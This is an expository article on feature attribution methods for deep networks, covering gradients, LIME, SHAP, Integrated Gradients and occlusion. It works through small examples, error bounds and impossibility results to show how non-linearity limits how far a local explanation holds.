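# Non-linearity and the reliability of input attributions in deep networks

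## Input attributions and what local and global mean

An input attribution is a list of scores, one for each feature of a model's input, that shows how much each feature mattered to one prediction. The features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a film review or the columns of a loan application. People who build or audit machine-learning models compute attributions because a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple units, does not give a readable reason for its predictions. A doctor can use the scores to see which symptoms weighed towards a diagnosis, and a developer can use them to notice that an image classifier relies on the background. An explainer is an algorithm that takes a model and an input, called the explained input, and returns an attribution.

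Most attributions are additive, meaning they treat the combined effect of several features as the sum of their separate effects. This is exactly right for a linear model. A deep network is non-linear, so its response to a change in one feature depends on the values of all the features, and scores that are accurate for one input can be misleading for another.

### A linear model

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the simple case with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

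C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

Each extra dollar in the first investment adds 1.05 dollars to the prediction, and each extra dollar in the second adds 10. These weights are the same at every input, so they describe the whole model.

A saver with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second gets a prediction of 115,000, with 105,000 from the first investment and 10,000 from the second. The first investment therefore ranks higher by contribution, although the second has the larger weight. Both rankings are correct because they measure different things. A weight is a sensitivity score, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. The 105,000 is a contribution score, the share of the output due to a feature, measured relative to a reference input called the baseline, which here is a saver with nothing invested.

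A different baseline gives different contributions. Suppose the average customer holds 80,000 dollars in the first investment and 2,000 in the second, for a prediction of 104,000. Relative to this baseline, the saver's first investment contributes 1.05 × 20,000 = 21,000 and the second contributes 10 × (−1,000) = −10,000. The contributions sum to 11,000, the difference between the saver's prediction and the average customer's. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive the same rule, weight times distance from the average, for linear models with independent features. On a linear model, the usual contribution methods all follow this rule when they share a baseline, and their scores differ from the weights only by being multiplied by each input's distance from that baseline.

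### The common methods

Here f is the model, x is the input being explained, x′ is the baseline and d is the number of features. The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which plays the role of the weight in a linear model. It measures how fast the output would change if feature i changed by a tiny amount. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives gradient × input, xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. This estimates how much the output would fall if the feature were reduced to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant.

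Occlusion directly measures how much the output falls when a feature is removed. It replaces a single feature xᵢ with its baseline value x′ᵢ, runs the model again and records f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ). For images, people usually slide a grey patch across the picture. Ancona and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on patch size. In their example, the scores concentrate on the main subject only when the patches are large.

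LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a small linear model around the explained input. The algorithm first describes the input as a list of switches, for instance one for each word or each patch of similar pixels. It turns random switches off, asks the model for its output on each altered copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Then it looks for the linear model g that minimises

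Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(s))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here s is a setting of the switches, z is the altered copy it produces, D is a distance, and σ is the width of the weighting. The term Ω caps the number of features in the explanation. The coefficients of g give the short weighted sum that best reproduces the model's output on those altered copies.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, treats features as the players and the prediction as the payoff. Let v(S) be the expected output when one knows only the features in the set S. The score is then

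φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering. So the score answers the question of how much the expected prediction changes, on average over all orders of disclosure, when feature i becomes known.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

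IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients measures how much of the total change in output accrued through feature i as all the features moved together from baseline to input. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that its scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). By the chain rule, summing slope times rate of movement over the features gives the rate at which f changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Shapley values are complete by construction. Gradient × input and occlusion are not complete, as the product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ shows. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1, and setting either feature to zero reduces it to 0, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each feature one half.

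Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ sets the minimum, while Shapley values split it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

Ancona and colleagues proposed a condition called Sensitivity-n, which requires more than a correct total. The scores of any n features must sum to the change in output from removing exactly those n. They compared gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and two methods that pass scores backwards through the layers. All five satisfy the condition for every n only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, and in that case all five agree. This result is about the five methods jointly,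 so some of them can still satisfy the condition on a non-linear model. A single score per feature cannot represent interactions, but if the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, the features do not interact, and occlusion and Integrated Gradients satisfy the condition for every n.

### Why a deep network is not linear

Each layer of a network takes weighted sums of its inputs, which is a linear step, and then applies a non-linear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive (the unit is "on") and zero otherwise (the unit is "off"). While the pattern of on and off units stays fixed, the whole network computes one linear function plus a constant. A part of the input space where this holds is called a linear region.

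*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives a network of six ReLU units that shows the collapse. The network computes f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)). At the input (1, 1.1), the first layer computes x, y and −y, and the unit for −y is off because its input is negative. The second layer computes −x + y and y, and the output is (−x + y) − y = −x, which is −1. The gradient is (−1, 0), so y appears irrelevant. At (1.1, 1), −x + y is negative, so its unit is off and the output is −y, which is again −1. The gradient is now (0, −1), so x appears irrelevant. The two neighbouring inputs have the same prediction but attribute it to different variables, and each attribution is exactly right in its own region.

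Gradients can also miss an input's effect where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. Integrated Gradients attributes this full difference to x, because the first half of its path from 0 to 2 crosses the slope.

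The number and size of a network's regions determine how far a gradient remains exact. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026), Gaines and Bi explain that a ReLU network is non-linear only at the boundaries between regions. In their small example, three units acting on two inputs divide the plane into seven regions, and a fourth unit in the next layer splits six of those in two. They prove that a region has on average at most 2d neighbours, where d is the number of inputs, whatever the network's depth and width, and that the average approaches this limit as the network grows. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, the limit is an average of 1,568 neighbours, each with its own linear function.

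*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that in a network with random starting weights, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is inversely proportional to the number of units, so in a large network a small change to the input can cross a boundary. It also finds far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum, which grows exponentially with depth. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of trained networks in which many neighbouring regions have similar linear functions. Crossing a boundary may therefore change the function little, and a count of regions can overstate how non-linear a network is in effect. The count also depends on how a linear region is defined. Stargalla and colleagues identify six non-equivalent definitions in the literature, which give between three and seven regions for their six-unit network.

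Many current networks have no regions in which they are exactly linear. Smooth units replace the sharp corner of the ReLU with a curve. Attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different words, multiplies values by weights that depend on the input. Normalisation layers divide by a quantity computed from the input. In these networks the gradient changes continuously with the input, so a linear description is exact only at a point.

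Curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) measures it as the norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, relative to the norm of the gradient:

C(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖

Dividing by the gradient matters because doubling a model's output doubles its Hessian without making the function any less linear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1, the output has risen by 0.993 from its value at zero, while the gradient has fallen to 0.034. The function looks almost flat there and its Hessian is small, but C(x) equals 5 at every point, so the function bends as much relative to its slope at x = 1 as it does where it rises steeply.

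In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero inside every linear region and undefined on the boundaries, so calculating it at a single input inside a region gives zero curvature, however close the next boundary is. Measuring curvature therefore requires smoothing the units or comparing gradients across a finite step. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) uses a different measure, based on how fast derivatives grow as their order increases.

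### Local and global

Writers on attribution use "local" and "global" for three different contrasts. Ancona and colleagues apply them to sensitivity and contribution scores. They call a gradient a local attribution because it concerns tiny changes around the input, and gradient × input a global one because it concerns the whole distance from a baseline. Both explain a single prediction. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts this usage and warns that other work uses the words differently. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020), for example, calls the coefficients of a linear model a global attribution, whereas Ancona and colleagues call them local, and it describes methods that need a baseline as semi-local.

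In the more common usage, a local explanation covers one decision and a global explanation covers the whole model, as in the taxonomy of *Robust Explainability* (2021). Ribeiro and colleagues used this distinction when they wrote that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since a feature can matter for one input but not in general. Their own example shows that a general conclusion needs more evidence than one local explanation. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of unseen posts, but LIME's scores for one post rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Those scores raised a suspicion about the model, but the support for a general conclusion came from a count over the training examples, in which "Posting" occurred in 22% of them and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

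We can also judge an explainer locally, by how accurate an attribution is at its own input, or globally, by how often the explainer is accurate over all the inputs the model will receive. Suppose we use the gradient to explain the six-unit network above and require it to hold within a distance of 0.5. It meets that standard perfectly at every input more than 0.5 from a boundary. But if most of the data lie close to the line y = x, with x and y both above zero, the gradient fails on most of them, and testing it at one input where it succeeds would not show this.

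The reliability of attributions depends mainly on this last contrast, because a hospital or bank that adopts an explainer relies on it for cases nobody has yet checked. The other senses also matter. Whether a score measures sensitivity or contribution determines what counts as an error, and anyone who generalises from single explanations to the whole model needs those explanations to be accurate on more than the inputs they happened to see.

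### What "locally faithful" leaves open

An attribution is usually claimed to be a faithful local description of a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to match the model's behaviour "in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of interpretability research, warns that gradient-based explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation they rely on, and most of the other methods can be read as local approximations too. The claim that an attribution is locally faithful is neither true nor false until someone specifies a neighbourhood, a measure of error and a set of inputs.

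In the six-unit network, the gradient's accuracy depends on the size of the neighbourhood. At (1, 1.1), the gradient describes the model exactly for every input within a distance of about 0.07, but it gives the wrong feature for nearly half of the inputs within a distance of 1. LIME's neighbourhood is a set of altered copies of the input that lack, on average, about half of its features, with weights that depend on a width σ chosen by the user. These copies may be too far from the original to count as local.

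The kind of error also matters. The gradient at (1, 1.1), when applied at (1.2, 1.1), predicts an output of −1.2, while the model returns −1.1. The numerical error is modest, but the ranking of the features is completely wrong. Lundberg and Lee's property of "local accuracy" is narrower than its name suggests, because it only requires the baseline value plus all the scores to equal the output at the explained input. An attribution can meet that requirement and still predict nothing correctly at a nearby input.

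A claim about one prediction needs different evidence from a claim about an explainer. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest estimating how well LIME's linear explanation fits the model on altered copies of the input, and showing the user that estimate. This warns the user when the fit is poor for that prediction, but only within the neighbourhood LIME itself defines.

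### Choices behind the scores

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to five choices that people often don't state when they publish attributions. Small functions show the effect of each choice. In the table, the scores for x₁·x₂ are all for the input (1, 1).

| Choice | What it settles | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | For f = x₁, where x₂ always equals x₁ in the data: (1, 0) or (½, ½) |
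| Reference | What one compares the prediction with | For x₁·x₂: baseline (0, 0) gives (½, ½), baseline (1, 0) gives (0, 1) |
| Path | The route from baseline to input | For x₁·x₂ from (0, 0): a straight line gives (½, ½), moving x₁ first gives (0, 1) |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | For a linear fit to x₁·x₂: all four on-off copies give (½, ½), leaving out the one with both features off gives (1, 1) |
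| Conservation rule | How each layer divides a score among its inputs | Two networks that compute the same function can get different scores |

The value function is the easiest of these to overlook. There are two ways to make a feature absent. The first is to replace it with values from elsewhere in the data, regardless of the other features. With this method, x₂ gets zero credit in the model f = x₁, which ignores x₂. The second is to average over the cases that match the features still present. With this method, x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it, because x₁ can be inferred from x₂ in this data. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way, but to make the calculation feasible they assume the features are independent, which makes it equivalent to the first.

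Methods that use conservation rules pass the output back through the layers, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it. Sundararajan and colleagues object that scores from one such method, DeepLIFT, can depend on the network's implementation as well as the function it computes.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only when the methods share these choices. They propose a ten-item reporting checklist. Three items specify the question: the model and the output being explained, the features, and the baseline. Four specify the method: the value function or perturbation distribution, the path or sampling design, the axioms the method satisfies, and the approximation error. The last three cover evidence: a check that the scores change when the model's weights are randomised, one measure each of faithfulness and stability,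 and the known failure modes that apply.

Two sample reports show the format. One covers Shapley values for a credit-risk model with 14 columns, and discloses that the 0.71 correlation between income and debt-to-income ratio distorts the scores for both. The other covers Integrated Gradients on an image classifier, with a blurred image as the baseline and 200 steps along the path.

A reader of such a report could reproduce the scores and would know what they measure, but this would not show whether the scores hold for other inputs. The credit-risk sample gives its faithfulness error as a single figure, 0.012 under random noise of a stated size. The checklist does not require a report to state how many inputs such a figure is based on or how widely the error varies among them.

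## Proofs about approximation: how error grows away from the explained input

A gradient attribution gives a linear prediction of the model's output at other inputs. The prediction is the output at the explained input plus the sum, over all features, of each feature's slope times the change in that feature. The error depends on how far the input moves and how fast the gradient changes along the way.

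### The error of a gradient explanation

Suppose the gradient of f changes at a rate of at most β, so that for any two inputs x and y

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖

Bubeck (2014), in *Convex Optimization*, a text on algorithms for minimising functions, proves that the linear prediction from x then misses the output at x + h by at most half β times the squared distance:

|f(x + h) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·h| ≤ (β/2)·‖h‖²

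The proof follows the straight line from x to x + h, whose points are x + th for t from 0 to 1. The true change in output is the integral of ∇f(x + th)·h over t, while the linear prediction holds the integrand at its starting value, ∇f(x)·h. The point x + th is at distance t‖h‖ from x, so the gradient there has changed by at most βt‖h‖, and the two integrands differ by at most βt‖h‖². Integrating over t gives the bound β‖h‖²/2. The proof does not require f to be convex, so the bound applies to any network whose gradient changes at a limited rate.

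The product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ illustrates the bound. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), which changes by exactly the distance moved, so β = 1. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1).

- At (0.9, 0.9) the linear prediction is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the model returns 0.81. The error is 0.01. The squared distance is 0.02, so the bound is also 0.01.
- At (0, 0) the linear prediction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the model returns 0. The error is 1. The squared distance is 2, so the bound is also 1.

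The second step is ten times as long as the first, and its error is a hundred times as large. For a general step (h₁, h₂), the error is exactly h₁·h₂, which reaches the bound when both features move by the same amount. When only one feature moves, the gradient gives the exact change at any distance, so all of its error in this example comes from the interaction between the two features.

The bound also implies that a user who can tolerate an error of τ can rely on the gradient within a distance of √(2τ/β) of the explained input. With β = 1 and τ = 0.01, that distance is about 0.14, and a fourfold increase in β halves it.

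An error of 0.01 matters more where the model is nearly flat than where it is steep. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022), which proposed the normalised curvature C(x) defined earlier, therefore divides the error by the size of the gradient. It gives an upper limit for this ratio of half the largest C(x) times the distance. The distance should be squared, and even then the limit is only approximately right for short steps. It fails over a longer step in the earlier example 1 − e^(−5x), where C(x) is always 5. From x = 1 to x = 0, the gradient misses nearly all of the fall in the output, and the error is 28 times the gradient, while the limit is 2.5. The limit fails because the slope grows steeply along the step, and C(x) compares the curvature at each point with the slope at that same point. A bound that holds for long steps has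 to compare the largest curvature along the step with the slope at the explained input.

A nonlinear ReLU network has no finite β, because its gradient jumps at the boundaries between linear regions, but the same argument still gives a bound. The linear prediction is exact until the path reaches a boundary. If the gradient jump there has size J, the error is at most J times the distance travelled beyond the boundary. In the six-unit network of the previous section, the path from (1, 1.1) to (1.2, 1.1) crosses a boundary halfway, where the gradient jumps from (−1, 0) to (0, −1). This jump has size √2, so the bound is 0.14. The actual error is 0.1. The problem remains for smooth units that closely imitate the ReLU. Srinivas and colleagues show that the normalised curvature of softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU, can be as high as the parameter that sets the sharpness of its corner.

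All these bounds depend on a β that holds along the whole step, which cannot be determined from the gradient at one input. Srinivas and colleagues derive an upper limit on a network's curvature from the slopes and curvatures of its layers, but the limit multiplies the slopes together and can grow exponentially with depth. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that without some limit on how fast the gradient changes, a user cannot infer anything from a gradient about the model's behaviour at other inputs.

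### Contribution scores on the same example

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both split the product's output equally at (1, 1), as in the previous section. On the straight path from the zero baseline, the input and the gradient are both (α, α). The average of α from 0 to 1 is one half, so Integrated Gradients assigns one half to each feature. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be switched on. The feature switched on first adds nothing, because the other is still zero, and the second adds 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is also one half.

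Removing a feature with a score of 0.5 here would reduce the output to zero, though a reader could easily take the score to mean that the output would fall by half. The table compares the model with the two linear functions that these attributions imply.

| Input | Model | Gradient at (1, 1): x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Equal split: 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
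| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The equal split matches the model at the explained input and at the baseline, as completeness requires, but is off by 0.5 when one feature is missing. The gradient matches the model when at most one feature is missing, but is off by 1 when both are. No linear function matches all four rows, because its values at (1, 1) and (0, 0) must have the same sum as its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0), while for the model these sums are 1 and 0.

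### Eight methods as linear fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that many attribution methods differ in just this way, by fitting a linear function to the model at different sets of inputs. They define local function approximation as the search for the simple model g that minimises an expected loss:

g* = argmin E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from a distribution Z

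Here x₀ is the explained input, ξ is random noise added to x₀ or multiplied by it, and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g on the noisy input. The noise distribution Z defines the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues accept a loss as valid only if it is zero exactly when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood.

Their table includes three methods not yet discussed. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds continuous noise instead of switching features off. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear regression.

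| Method | Altered copies of the input | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise added, with a width that shrinks to zero | The model's gradient |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | The model's gradient |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | The model's output |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | The model's gradient |
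| Gradient × input | Whole input multiplied by a random number from a to 1, as a approaches 1 | The model's gradient |
| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight on copies close to the original | The model's output |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with weights from the Shapley formula | The model's output |
| Occlusion | One random feature set to zero | The fall in the model's output |

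The proofs for the gradient methods use the fact that the mean of a set of values is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them. For SmoothGrad, the loss is the average of ‖∇f(x₀ + ξ) − w‖², so the best weights w are the average gradient over the noisy copies of the input, which is what SmoothGrad returns. As the noise shrinks to zero, this average approaches the plain gradient. For Integrated Gradients, the noise rescales the input, and by the chain rule the slope with respect to the scale of feature i is xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ. Averaging this slope over all scales from 0 to 1 gives the Integrated Gradients score for a zero baseline.

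One can check the KernelSHAP result on the product. The Shapley weights are infinite for the copy with every feature and the copy with none, so the fitted function must be exact at (1, 1) and (0, 0). Its two coefficients must therefore sum to 1, and the fit to the remaining copies, (0, 1) and (1, 0), is best when each coefficient is 0.5.

In this framework, a "local" neighbourhood can shrink to a point, as it does for the plain gradient, or extend to the baseline, as it does for Integrated Gradients. The framework excludes DeepLIFT, whose scores depend on how a network is implemented and so cannot be the best fit to the function the network computes. Han and colleagues also leave out guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, two methods for images, because earlier work found that their output is partly independent of the model.

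### The no free lunch theorem

If an explanation is a fit to one neighbourhood, it may be a poor fit to another. Han and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let G be the class of simple models that may serve as explanations, such as all linear functions. Define the distance from f to G as the smallest worst-case loss that any member of G can achieve over the whole input space:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of ( max over x of the loss of g at x )

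The theorem states that if an explanation g* has loss at most ε throughout some neighbourhood of x₀, then x₀ has another neighbourhood in which the largest loss of g* is at least d(f, G).

1. Let x_adv be the input, anywhere in the input space, at which g* has its largest loss.
2. The loss at x_adv is at least d(f, G), because g* belongs to G and d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case loss in G.
3. Take as the new neighbourhood all points on the straight line from x₀ to x_adv, each equally likely. This neighbourhood contains x_adv, so the largest loss in it is at least d(f, G).

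On the unit square, the linear function 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ − 0.25 differs from the product by (x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5), which is never more than 0.25 in size. No linear function has a smaller maximum error, because the errors at the four corners must together account for the mismatch of 1 between the sums in the earlier table, which requires at least one error of 0.25 or more. If we measure loss as absolute error, d(f, G) is therefore 0.25.

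The gradient at (1, 1) has its largest error at (0, 0), so the neighbourhood in the proof is the whole diagonal of the square. The error there is 1, well above 0.25, but (0, 0) is 1.41 away from the explained input. Within 0.1 of that input, the error is at most 0.005. The proof never uses ε or the original neighbourhood, and x_adv can be as far away as the input space allows. The theorem therefore limits how far an explanation holds, but is compatible with any level of accuracy close to the input. It also concerns the largest loss in the new neighbourhood, so if the model has a narrow spike at x_adv, the average loss along the line can still be close to zero.

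Han and colleagues conclude that no method can be best in every neighbourhood. The theorem does not compare methods, but the gradient and the equal split can be compared on the product. At the input (1 − t, 1 − t), the gradient has an error of t² and the equal split has an error of t(1 − t). The gradient is therefore more accurate until t reaches one half, after which the equal split is. Which attribution is more faithful depends on how far the input moves.

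*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) derives a related limit by measuring a function's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation's shortest program is shorter than the model's, the explanation must differ from the model on some input, because otherwise the same program would also compute the model. This applies to all explanations, including non-linear ones. Like the no free lunch theorem, the result does not show where the difference lies. Rao also argues that an explanation of a restricted region can be much simpler than one of the whole model and still be accurate in that region.

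### A guarantee for a stated neighbourhood

Positive results are possible once the neighbourhood is fixed. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) describe each input by yes-or-no features, coded +1 and −1, and seek a linear explanation w with at most k non-zero scores. The scores must reproduce the prediction exactly, so that w·x = f(x). In their example, a model sets a borrower's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation assigns −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history.

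Their neighbourhood consists of altered inputs z. The probability of z is multiplied by e^(−σ) for each feature that differs from x, so a large σ keeps the altered inputs close to x. Koriche and colleagues compare two errors. The fidelity error is the average squared gap between the explanation's prediction w·z and the model's output f(z), divided by four. The relevance error measures how far the model's output departs from f(x) on only those altered inputs for which the explanation predicts the same value as for x. For the borrower, a low relevance error means that similar applicants with the same weighted sum would get nearly the same rate.

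The theorem is that the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error, where k is the number of scored features. Each feature stays unchanged with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), independently of the others, so all k scored features stay unchanged with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. When they do, the explanation's value stays at f(x). The relevance error averages only over inputs where the explanation's value is f(x), so these inputs make up at least that share of the neighbourhood. The two errors are the same quantity on these inputs, and averaging over them alone can raise the error by at most a factor of one over their share. With five scored features, the factor is 32 if σ is 0, which makes all inputs equally likely, and 1.9 if σ is 2, which gives each feature about a 12% chance of changing.

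The guarantee is weak when the fidelity error of the best sparse explanation is large, as it may be if the model is strongly non-linear in the neighbourhood. Still, the theorem lets a user bound the relevance error by measuring the average fit on random copies, which is easy, whereas finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is computationally intractable for neural networks.

Koriche and colleagues also found that LIME systematically fails to reproduce f(x) at the explained input. It sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their own explanations, which they attributed to LIME not having to match the prediction. For the product, for example, the linear function with the smallest worst-case error on the unit square predicts 0.75 at (1, 1), where the model returns 1. In their experiments, LIME had a higher relevance error than their methods across the settings they varied.

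### When the model itself is linear

The no free lunch theorem imposes no constraint when f belongs to G, because d(f, G) is then zero. Han and colleagues use this case to choose among methods. Their principle of model recovery requires that, when f is in G, a method return f exactly for at least one noise distribution of the type it uses.

For linear models with continuous inputs, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return the weights. Integrated Gradients, gradient × input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For the saver in the previous section, these five would return the contributions, 105,000 and 10,000, instead of the weights. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a small change to the loss would remove the final multiplication by the input from Integrated Gradients, which would then return the weights.

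Methods that switch features on and off have a more serious problem with continuous inputs. Suppose the model is sin(w·x) with w = π, and the explained input is x = 1. These methods test only x = 1 and x = 0, and the output is zero at both. They therefore cannot distinguish this model from one with w = 2π, or from one that always returns zero, no matter how they weight the two points. Han and colleagues recommend methods that add continuous noise for continuous data, and on-off methods for binary data.

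They tested the framework on a data set of 2,938 national life expectancy records with 20 features and another of 9,871 home equity credit applications with 24 features. For each data set, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers of eight units. They explained 100 random test inputs per model, using 1,000 altered copies for each explanation that needed them.

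In one experiment, they computed attributions both with standard software and by directly minimising the corresponding loss. The two versions of a method were closer to each other than to other methods, as the theory predicts. In another, when they explained the regression models, the gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, while the other five methods they tested recovered weight times input. Finally, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured the change in output, which should be small if the ranking is right. Which methods did best depended on how the features were altered. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best when features were set to zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when Gaussian noise was added.

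These networks may be only slightly non-linear. On life expectancy, the mean squared test error was 0.000098 for linear regression and 0.000082 for the three-layer network. On the credit data, logistic regression was 74% accurate and each network was 75% accurate. Models with similar accuracy can compute different functions, but these experiments are weak evidence about networks that depend heavily on interactions.

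### Why a complete attribution cannot stay constant

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that no attribution with one score per feature can in general satisfy both completeness and weak dependence. Weak dependence means that, within a region where the model is exactly linear, the scores may depend on the weights and intercept of the linear function but not on where the input lies. One might expect this property, since the same linear function applies to every input in the region.

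Their version of completeness is broader than the usual one, which requires the scores to sum to the output. It requires only that some fixed rule can calculate the output from the scores and the input.

1. Within a region, the model is w·x + b, which takes d weights and one intercept to specify, or d + 1 numbers in all.
2. Under weak dependence, the attribution turns these d + 1 numbers into d scores. Two different linear functions must therefore share the same scores.
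3. Completeness requires one rule to return the outputs of both functions from the same scores, at every input in the region. But two different linear functions cannot agree throughout a region, so no such rule exists.

The second step assumes that the scores vary continuously with the weights and intercept. Without that assumption, a contrived code could pack two numbers into one, but no attribution method in use does so. The gradient, for example, is 2 for both 2x + 1 and 2x + 5, so nobody can calculate the output at x = 3 from the gradient and the input alone.

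Adding a baseline does not resolve the conflict in general. The functions 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and 2 − ReLU(2 − x) both have a slope of 1 at the baseline x = 0 and a slope of 0 at x = 3, but between those inputs the first rises by 1 and the second by 2. Srinivas and Fleuret identify two cases in which the conflict disappears, when the input and the baseline lie in the same linear region and when the network has no bias terms (the constants that units add to their weighted sums). The six-unit network has no bias terms, and at (1, 1.1) its gradient (−1, 0) multiplied by the input gives the output of −1.

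Integrated Gradients is complete, so its scores must vary within a region. Srinivas and Fleuret use a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and zero elsewhere. The inputs (4, 4) and (1.5, 1.5) both lie where the function is 3x₁ + x₂. From a zero baseline, the path to (4, 4) spends a quarter of its length in the region with gradient (1, 3) and three quarters in the region with gradient (3, 1):

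- x₁ gets 4 × (¼·1 + ¾·3) = 10
- x₂ gets 4 × (¼·3 + ¾·1) = 6

The path to (1.5, 1.5) spends two thirds of its length in the region with gradient (1, 3):

- x₁ gets 1.5 × (⅔·1 + ⅓·3) = 2.5
- x₂ gets 1.5 × (⅔·3 + ⅓·1) = 3.5

So x₁ ranks first at one input and x₂ at the other, although the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ at both. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. Their function jumps at some boundaries, which a ReLU network cannot do, but the result does not depend on the jumps. The continuous function

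f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1)

agrees with theirs in both regions and gives the same scores. It is also a sum of a curve in x₁ and a curve in x₂. At (4, 4) the curves are worth 10 and 6, and at (1.5, 1.5) they are worth 2.5 and 3.5. The Integrated Gradients scores are therefore exactly right as contributions since the baseline. They mislead only someone who reads them as sensitivities, or who carries the ranking from one input over to another in the same region.

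### Adding the bias terms

Srinivas and Fleuret resolve the conflict by giving scores to the biases as well as to the inputs. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies the output by k. Differentiating f(kx) = k·f(x) with respect to k, at k = 1, gives f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. To include biases, they treat each one as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The same argument then gives

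f(x) = ∇ₓf·x + ∇_b f·b

where b lists all the biases. They call the input gradient, together with the product of each bias and its gradient, the full-gradient.

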